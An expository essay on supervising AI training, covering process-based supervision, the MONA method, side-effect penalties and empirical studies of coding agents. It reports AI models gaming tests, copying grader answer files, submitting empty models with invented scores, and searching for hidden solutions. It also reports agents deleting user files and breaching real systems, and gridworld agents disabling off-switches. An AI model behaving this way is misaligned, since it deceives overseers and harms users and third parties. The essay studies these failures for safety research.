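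Organisations faced the same choice long before AI developers did. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) asks whether managers can measure the results of a given kind of work and whether they understand how the work produces those results. His four examples cover the possible combinations of answers.

| | Managers understand the method | Managers don't fully understand the method |
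|---|---|---|
| **They can measure results** | Moon landing: watch the work or measure the result | Fashion boutique: measure the result |
| **They can't measure results well** | Tin-can factory: watch the work | Research laboratory: neither works |

Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a dress shop can easily count its sales. In a tin-can factory, a manager who sees every machine and worker following the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. The Moon landing could be controlled either by checking results or by watching steps, and Ouchi says the cheaper method is normally preferable. For the Moon landing, the better choice was to watch every step, because a single failure would have cost too much.

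In school mathematics with an answer key, as in the Moon landing, both the steps and the result can be checked, but a failure in school mathematics does almost no harm. Checking answers is then the easier choice, which is probably the main reason it became dominant. Chip design is closer to the boutique, because the result can be measured but it is harder to judge which steps will lead to a good one. A literature review is closer to the factory, because a careful reader can tell whether each step follows good practice but may never find out whether the conclusion is true.

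Research laboratories are the difficult case because it may take decades before anyone knows whether a discovery is valuable, and no set of rules reliably produces one. Ouchi observes that such organisations rely on choosing people whose long training has given them the right values, and on traditions that newcomers absorb slowly. The Tukanoan method of preparing cassava is a similar case. Cooks did best by following tradition, which for an AI means copying actions.

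Much of the work that Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted AI to do, including long-range forecasting and research on AI safety itself, is also of this kind. They propose dividing it into short tasks that people do understand, so that someone can judge each one as a manager judges the work in the tin-can factory. This is straightforward for finding and assessing published studies, but it is much less clear how to divide up the work of coming up with an idea that makes a study worth running.

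## Rewarding steps for their predicted consequences

A line of school mathematics is good if it follows from the line before. In longer projects, such as planning a series of experiments, a step is usually good because of what it will lead to. A judge can therefore score each step before anyone carries it out, based on what they expect it to achieve. The designers can make sure later events never change the score.

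This option lies between copying actions and rewarding results. The learner can take steps that no demonstrator would take, as long as the judge can see why they would help. It earns nothing extra when a step turns out well for reasons the judge did not foresee.

### Asking what a person would approve of

Christiano proposed an early version in 2014 and called it an *approval-directed agent*. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike an ordinary chess program, which plays moves that win, an approval-directed one plays moves that the overseer thinks will win. The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits how good the decisions can be.

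Christiano expected this design to fail more gently than one that pursues a goal. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will do its job carelessly too, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. The overseer only has to judge the next action, so they may need to be only slightly more capable than the agent, and designers could improve both together.

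The ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a crossing that ends in the river, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour.

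### Keeping later events out of training

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a similar idea in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). The AI is rewarded for producing a plan that looks good to the people who read it, regardless of how well the plan works. It can therefore gain only by influencing its readers, a much simpler process to guard than everything in the world that an AI rewarded for results could gain by interfering with. Karnofsky thought such systems would be limited but might still be capable enough to improve cybersecurity or find new ways to make AI safe.

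Byrnes at first found the idea empty, because each proposed step that people can read is itself the outcome of thinking they can't see. After a long exchange with Karnofsky, he worked out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* what makes the scheme different. In the essay's example, an AI thinks for hours, cut off from the outside world, and then proposes an email. When an auditor scores a proposal, training adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous proposal, so it never adjusts behaviour from a period in which the AI acted on the world and then benefited from the consequences.

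Byrnes thinks this solves one specific problem. Suppose an AI gains a little money or influence it shouldn't have, nobody notices, and it does better at its task as a result. Ordinary training reinforces what it did, so it does more of the same, and this could continue until people can no longer control the AI. If the training signal stops at each proposal, the extra success never reinforces the behaviour that caused it. The AI can still act in the world, because a simple program can carry out its proposals whenever nobody is auditing them.

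### The objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. It addresses only *multi-step* hacks, in which at least two steps are each necessary.

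In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner chooses action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The second term gives the action credit for every reward that follows. A *myopic*, or short-sighted, learner maximises only the first term, $r(s_i,a_i)$, which is the same as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. It has no reason to prepare for anything. MONA restores the foresight by adding a score from the judge:

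$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and the *approval* $r^A$ is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

For example, suppose a robot has to stack blocks in two steps, and a camera scores the stack at the end. In the first step, the robot chooses where to build. If it builds in the open, it succeeds in 80% of attempts, and the camera scores them correctly. If it builds behind a large box, the camera can see only the top block, so the robot can balance one block on a pile of rubbish and always get full marks. The judge hasn't thought about the camera but can see that the space behind the box is cramped, so they expect a good stack in 60% of attempts there, compared with 80% in the open.

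| First step | Immediate reward | Average camera score later | Ordinary total | Approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in the open | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Build behind the box | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning (with $\gamma = 1$) sends the robot behind the box, while MONA keeps it in the open. In the second step, the camera's score is the immediate reward, so both methods maximise it. But a robot in the open can raise that score only by building a real stack.

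The judge only had to see no advantage in building behind the box, and didn't have to realise that it would fool the camera. If they had thought the two places equally good, MONA would have given the robot no reason to prefer either. The robot might then have gone behind the box by chance and cheated in the second step.

### What the learner has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the general result as a theorem about a diagram of causes and effects. The learner has an *incentive to control* something if it lies on a path from the learner's action to a reward that the learner is maximising. In their diagram, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ affects first. Ordinary reinforcement learning has paths such as

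$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_T \to r_T,$$

so the learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, every path runs from the action through $s_i$ and ends at that step's own immediate reward or approval. The learner has an incentive to control the first state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing after that. It can therefore still gain by misleading the judge about the present step.

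The proof fails if the approval depends on what happens later. A judge who waits to see $s_{i+1}$ adds the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r^A_i$, which gives the learner a reason to control $s_{i+1}$. In the block example, a judge who copied the camera's final score would give 1.0 for building behind the box, and an agent trained with MONA would choose to build there. In an experiment on loan decisions, MONA prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced, but the hacking returned when the researchers based approval on the results a fixed model got when it finished the task.

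The researchers list several ways to set approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the judge sets approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the judge finish the task | The learner can use only plans that the judge could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the learner carries on | The judge may still overrate a bad step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will earn a high reward without mentioning that it is a hack |
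| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the score | The learner may nudge the judge into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The AI can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the task in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than devising and carrying it out.

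They also prove a result that bears directly on the choice between approval and copying. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that a demonstrator with policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$, and suppose the judge sets approval to the expected value of $V_\pi$ after the step. The MONA learner then chooses the action that maximises

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s')\right],$$

which is the reward from taking action $a$ once and acting like the demonstrator afterwards. A standard theorem guarantees that a learner who does this in every state gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and therefore at least as much as a perfect copy. If the judge knows how well the best possible policy would do, MONA finds a best policy too.

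This guarantee assumes that the learner can take the same actions as the demonstrator, with the same effects. If it can't, a judge who asks "could I finish from here?" may approve the wrong step. A person might approve of lifting the edge of a plate because their own fingers could then get underneath, even though the robot's gripper could not. To avoid this mistake, the judge has to predict what the robot could do next, which requires knowing its abilities well.

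### A model that wrote its own tests

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for whether it was valid and correct, but not for whether the ten tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and the researchers ran each training method ten times. They also told the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was already too good for training to show much improvement.

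Both methods used the same scores. The score for the tests served as approval, since good tests help the final program only indirectly. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later score.

The model with ordinary training learned to write tests that were easy to pass. After 300 to 400 training steps, its programs looked competent, but its tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the words in a string, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, when asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged. Calling Python's sorting function would have added eight characters and reduced its score by 0.016 points. Later, the program returned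 a constant.

The model with ordinary training scored higher on the tests it wrote itself, but the MONA model did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

This result qualifies the case for judging steps. Ordinary training in this experiment scored each step, but the model still learned to cheat because the score for the final program also influenced how it learned to write the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning with added step scores still rewards the learner for setting up later measurements in its favour.

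MONA left a simpler hack available. In the second step, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. That hack needs only one step, so the researchers would have to detect it or design the reward to prevent it.

### A box in front of the camera

The other main experiment took place on a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera pointed along the bottom row towards the hole and ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn nearly twice as much by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

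To simulate a judge, the researchers calculated the best policy for a different reward, which gave 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 for the second. They used that policy's expected future score as the judge's approval. With this perfect approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did what the researchers wanted. As they let the agent optimise for rewards further ahead, it increasingly learned to block the camera.

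They then added random errors to the approval. Less accurate approval made the agent worse at the task when it looked only one step ahead. Letting it look further ahead helped, and even with large errors there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera. That horizon was easier to find when the hack took more steps. But in a real task, designers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

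The block-stacking example shows why moderate errors are tolerable. The judge prefers the open spot by 0.2. If the errors in the judge's two scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge will rank the spots wrongly about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this rises to 39%. Ordinary training chooses the hidden spot every time. But a very noisy judge can approve of a hack by accident, which may explain why an agent with no approval blocked the camera less often than one with very noisy approval. But the agent without approval had to look further ahead to solve the task at all.

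Some training methods avoid a hack only because the learner never discovers it. To rule this out for MONA, Farquhar and colleagues started training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. The network learned to push in a single box in about as many training steps as one trained from scratch.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the neural-network results released by the original team and adds a small test. Heath replaced the perfect judge with two models trained on examples. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to the hack. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

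| Training | Hacks | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row gives very little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it usually failed to do anything useful, which Heath attributes to too little training. Blocking the camera takes more moves than pushing in one box, so an agent that has barely learned the task is unlikely to have learned the hack. A run of the original length would be a much better test.

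### Good plans that the judge cannot foresee

In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. AlphaGo had learned from whole games, so it could credit a move for a win that came much later.

Suppose an expert judge had given move 37 a 45% chance of leading to a win and a conventional move 55%, when the true figure for move 37 was 65%. A program trained on the judge's approval would have played the conventional move and given up ten percentage points in its chance of winning. Even if it had worked out that move 37 was better, it would have received no extra reward for playing it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get move 37 from MONA.

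Go has a perfect measure of success, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In most other tasks, a strange plan with a high score could be a new discovery or a way of fooling the measurement, and the judge may not be able to tell which. An AI trained with MONA learns neither kind of plan. This makes MONA a bad choice for Go, but it may be a good choice for an AI that runs a company, where some ways of increasing the reported profit would be disastrous.

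Christiano described the same choice in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently lose a large range of things the AI could do.

Designers can reduce the loss by making the judge more capable. The AI can explain why a step would help, although this also gives it more chances to mislead the judge. Since approval is needed only during training, a judge can spend far longer on each step than it could once the AI is in use, and could even commission a research project. Designers can also let the learner optimise over several steps, but this allows hacks that can be completed within those steps. Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In the researchers'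 example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes expects the loss to go far beyond a few brilliant moves. He imagines an employee who cares only how the next step would look in an audit, not whether the project succeeds. While designing an aeroplane, the employee proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel for its bolts. This may be the right question, but to reward it properly, the auditor has to recognise that it is more useful than a million similar questions, and working that out could require redoing much of the project.

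Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. In another of his examples, an AI says it is uncertain about a laser safety rule and proposes buying the official standard for $225, though it may already know the rule. The auditor can reward questions that seem likely to help the AI, but can't see what the AI is actually unsure about.

For these reasons, Byrnes doubts that such an AI could achieve anything significant. He bases this on his view that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does, and warns that the argument may not apply to language models. Language models have already learned a great deal about how engineers run projects, so the auditor probably wouldn't have to teach them the value of every step. The experiments don't settle this, because none involved a long project with context the judge lacked.

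His other objection concerns *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system behaves well in training but acquires a goal that leads it to behave differently elsewhere. Planning ahead, inventing new strategies and predicting the auditor's reaction all help an AI write proposals that score well. The score depends on what the auditor expects to happen, so predicting the consequences helps the AI predict the score. Byrnes thinks the AI could come to care about those consequences directly. It might then propose a harmless-looking step as the start of a plan that the auditor would reject.

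The theorem about incentives doesn't rule this out, because it describes what training rewards, and a system can acquire goals that its training never directly rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks without guaranteeing that they won't occur. In a reply that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky says this kind of failure is possible but noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results. Byrnes answers that this may only mean rewarding results is even worse.

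The MONA researchers make more modest claims than either side of that debate. They advise designers to make each step small enough to judge accurately and to use other methods against single-step hacks. In 2025, they did not recommend using MONA yet, because developers could still usually notice and correct reward hacking. They think it may become necessary, though not sufficient, once AI systems can hack their rewards unnoticed. Developers who wait until then would have to accept worse measured performance to prevent a problem they can't see, while a competitor who kept ordinary training would appear to be doing better.

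## Side effects and gamed measurements

Suppose a robot earns its reward when a camera detects three stacked blocks. It might knock a laptop off the table and break it while making room for the stack. The broken laptop is a *side effect*, a change in the world that the reward neither requires nor penalises. The robot could also hold a photograph of a stack in front of the camera. This is a form of reward hacking because it satisfies the measurement without producing the outcome.

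These failures need different remedies. A better camera might detect the photograph, but it would not protect the laptop, because the stack next to the broken laptop is real. A penalty for broken objects would protect the laptop, but the photograph would still earn the same reward.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known early case of a gamed measurement. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A model learned a reward from these choices, and the robot practised to maximise it. About 900 choices, less than an hour of a person's time, taught one robot to do a backflip. Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its empty hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

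The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The fix was easy because somebody had noticed the trick and it depended on one camera angle. A robot that copied a person's grasps would probably never have discovered the trick, since a person demonstrating a grasp would have no reason to put a hand there.

### Harms that the demonstrator never had to avoid

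Side effects are harder to prevent when the learner can do things that the demonstrator can't, because a demonstration shows only which harms the person avoided among the options they had. A person who pushes a box around a glass of water shows that the glass matters. But if they aren't strong enough to drag the whole table, the demonstration gives no evidence about whether dragging it would be acceptable. Rewarding a stronger robot for the outcome would favour dragging the table if that were quicker, whatever else was on it.

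Weaker learners have this problem too. A robot that can't lift a heavy pot may drag it and scratch the worktop. The cook who demonstrated the task could lift the pot, so the demonstration doesn't show whether moving it is worth a scratch. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't supply this information, because demonstrations don't determine the reward in situations the demonstrator never enters.

Software agents can often do a task in ways that people wouldn't. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who had Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, clean up a computer desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. Someone who tidies files by hand usually looks at them first, but an agent can delete thousands with one command. A recording of a person tidying files might not show the agent when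 to hold back.

### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem that employers face. An employee divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time or attention, stronger rewards for a measured task draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. For example, bonuses for test scores may lead teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity.

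Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, and ignore the employee's dislike of uncertain pay, which the full model includes. The best strength for the bonus is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2,$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $k$ is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and $k$ is 0.8, the best bonus is only 0.2. If $k$ is 1, the best bonus is zero. This helps to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage, which earlier economic theory had found puzzling.

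Weakening the reward works for an employee who would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, but not for a robot that learns only from its reward. If sweeping the laptop away is the best way to earn 1 point, it is also the best way to earn 0.2, so the designers have to add the missing effects to the target. A language model is a little more like the employee, since it learns habits from human writing before outcome training begins.

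### A general penalty for side effects

Designers can't list every object that a robot might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore proposed a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

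Their deviation measure, *relative reachability*, counts the opportunities that the agent has destroyed. Let $R(x;y)$ be the probability that the agent can ever get from state $x$ to state $y$ if it acts as well as possible. (Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states $s$ in the set of possible states $\mathcal{S}$:

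$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

This penalty doesn't depend on a demonstration, so it also covers routes that only the learner can take.

Suppose a robot earns 1 by taking a direct route that breaks a vase, or 0.9 by walking round it. The robot can move freely about the room, so the vase is the only thing it can change permanently. The vase is intact in half of the possible states. Once it breaks, the robot can no longer reach any of those states, so $d = 0.5$. Walking round the vase has $d = 0$. If the robot pays the penalty once, the careful route wins when

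$$0.9 > 1 - 0.5\beta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta > 0.2.$$

The weight can also be too high. If a robot has to break an egg to make an omelette worth 1, and this rules out half of the possible states, then $\beta$ must be less than 2. Otherwise, the robot does better by not cooking.

A penalty weight that protects one vase may not protect several. Suppose the AI gains 0.1 for each vase it breaks, and its penalty is 0.3 times the fraction of states it rules out. If there is one vase, either intact or broken, breaking it rules out half of all states. The penalty is 0.15, so the AI leaves the vase intact. If there are three vases, breaking the first rules out half of all states, the second another quarter, and the third another eighth. The penalty for breaking all three is about 0.26, which is less than the 0.3 gained, so the AI breaks them.

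| Vases in the way | Saved by breaking them all | Penalty for breaking them all | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | goes round |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.225 | goes round |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2625 | breaks all three |

With ten vases, the weight would have to be slightly more than 1. This is still better than a simpler measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. That measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so a robot gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

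Reachability also depends on the robot's own abilities, so the more capable the robot is, the more of its damage counts as reversible. Under the version above, a software agent that can restore files from a backup would receive no penalty for deleting them. But the target doesn't make the agent restore them, and the user may not know how to.

### Choosing what to compare with

If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues call the resulting problem *interference* and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

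Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere but can lead to *offsetting*. In one example, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks.

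The *stepwise inaction* baseline instead compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it causes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. Just after a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had skipped its latest action, so the baseline includes the breakage. To catch such effects, the designers have to simulate what would happen with and without the action if the robot did nothing afterward.

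Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline for measuring side effects. If a robot driving along a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash. Spilling coffee in the car then looks harmless, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

### Keeping other goals within reach

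Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure opportunities by goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest total that the agent could earn from $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The new reward is

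$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator keeps the penalty on a similar scale whatever the size of the extra rewards, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. In the earlier example, if breaking the vase changed the attainable totals by 20% and walking round it left them unchanged, the careful route would score higher when $\lambda$ was greater than 0.5.

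The extra rewards don't have to describe what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would be stuck. They argue that this works because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, including ones the designers forgot to specify.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalises gains too. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so. But penalising gains can also discourage useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

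Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments. One version had a perfect model of the environment and could compare the effects of its actions nine steps ahead. Another learned by trial and error and compared acting with waiting only for the immediate step.

| Unwanted behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, with a model | AUP, by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
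| Traps a crate in a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumps into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Disables its off-switch | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Rescues a vase, then lets it break | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Stops a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

In the vase test, the agent with no penalty did better than the one with relative reachability, so a badly designed penalty can be worse than none. The version of relative reachability in this test ignored gains and used a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains. In a later comparison by Krakovna and colleagues, both measures did well with the stepwise baseline in all three environments where they tested it.

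The trial-and-error version failed the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. Suppose the only extra reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is the difference between these values, which is only 1. Comparing it with being switched off would give a penalty of 250.

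All these results come from tiny simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that such measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the agent must observe the state of the world, which it can't do in open-ended settings. Calculating exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as impractical for anything more complex than their grids.

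The weight is also hard to choose. Krakovna and colleagues picked the $\beta$ that gave the best result on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. Their experiments show that a good weight exists, but a designer who had that score could use it as the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the attainable totals with other scoring functions and adjusted the weight while the agent was running. This method provides guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though somebody still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

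### How often models game their tests

Software tests are the most common example of a measurement that today's models can game. A model can hard-code the expected answers, change the tests, or look for an answer file.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the test answers into their programs on 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% of clearly specified problems. On ambiguous problems, the rates were 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. These are all multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from very few problems. But the difference fits other evidence that models cheat more when an honest solution is hard to find. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2025 that other researchers had built impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

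*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured what models do on multi-step tasks with software tools that could be solved honestly but also offered realistic opportunities to cheat. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grading program and copied it, which took two steps instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model. It saw that the submission checker never loaded the model, so it submitted an empty model file and invented scores.

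Across 13 models, the rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. In 72% of cases, the model justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often treating it as a legitimate solution. Simple precautions, such as removing access to the grader's files, lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without reducing success on the tasks. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones.

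Newer models still look for answers in this way. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 difficult tasks from large software projects. Gui had removed later versions of the code from the test environment and blocked internet access, so the official solutions were unavailable. Nearly all the models searched for them anyway, especially on the hardest tasks. None did so on two easy tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file type. Opus 4.8 met Gui's criteria on only one task, and Gui considered that action ordinary engineering.

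These results don't give a general rate of cheating, because Gui chose tasks that were likely to provoke it and counted attempts over three runs. Some of the actions on Gui's list, such as looking at installed software, can also have innocent purposes. The trend over time is also unclear. *EvilGenie* found that newer Anthropic reasoning models gamed tests less than older ones, but could not rule out that the newer models still do so on harder tasks.

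### How often agents make changes nobody requested

A test of the final result can't detect most side effects, because the agent has completed the task. *AgentSpy* (2026) examined 88 cases in which an agent passed all three of its attempts at a task. Inspectors still flagged 16 of them (18%), most often for internet access that nobody had requested.

Other researchers have built tasks specifically to reveal side effects. *SNARE* (2026) tested combinations of four coding agents and five models on harmless requests over 10,000 runs. In about 19.5% of the tasks, the agent did what the user wanted but also did something unauthorised. For example, in a task that involved moving data, four pairings of agent and model exposed the passwords for a live system. The researchers selected scenarios that tended to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

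Telling an agent what it may do can make it much less likely to exceed the limits of its task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code never exceeded the limits when the instructions stated them, but it did in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that tests that state the limits measure whether an agent can follow a written rule. Most users don't write such rules, so the agent has to infer the limits from the context.

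Some of the resulting damage is serious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports of agents harming people's files, through incidents or deliberate exploits. Agents overwrote or wrote to files in 44% of the reports, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. These figures describe the kinds of damage people report, but we can't tell how often it happens without knowing how many tasks went well.

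Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the most serious recent cases. During security tests, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while trying to find a piece of secret information. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Harm to outsiders was a side effect in the sense used here, because finding the secret did not require it and the task did not penalise it. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

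Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. The model involved in the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates don't apply to normal use either.

### Whether outcome training is the cause

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the training and little else. In the MONA programming experiment, letting later scores influence how the model learned to write its tests made it write easy ones. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of a different attack, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while the standard Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. Rewarding hacks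 can cause much wider misconduct, but this doesn't establish that it caused the incidents in September's report.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the best evidence for models in general use. It compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four exploited flaws in their tasks more often afterwards, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate quadrupled in coding environments and rose by 43% elsewhere. This is good evidence that such training increases gaming, but it is less clear how much of the increase comes from rewarding outcomes as such and how much from flawed tasks that rewarded cheating.

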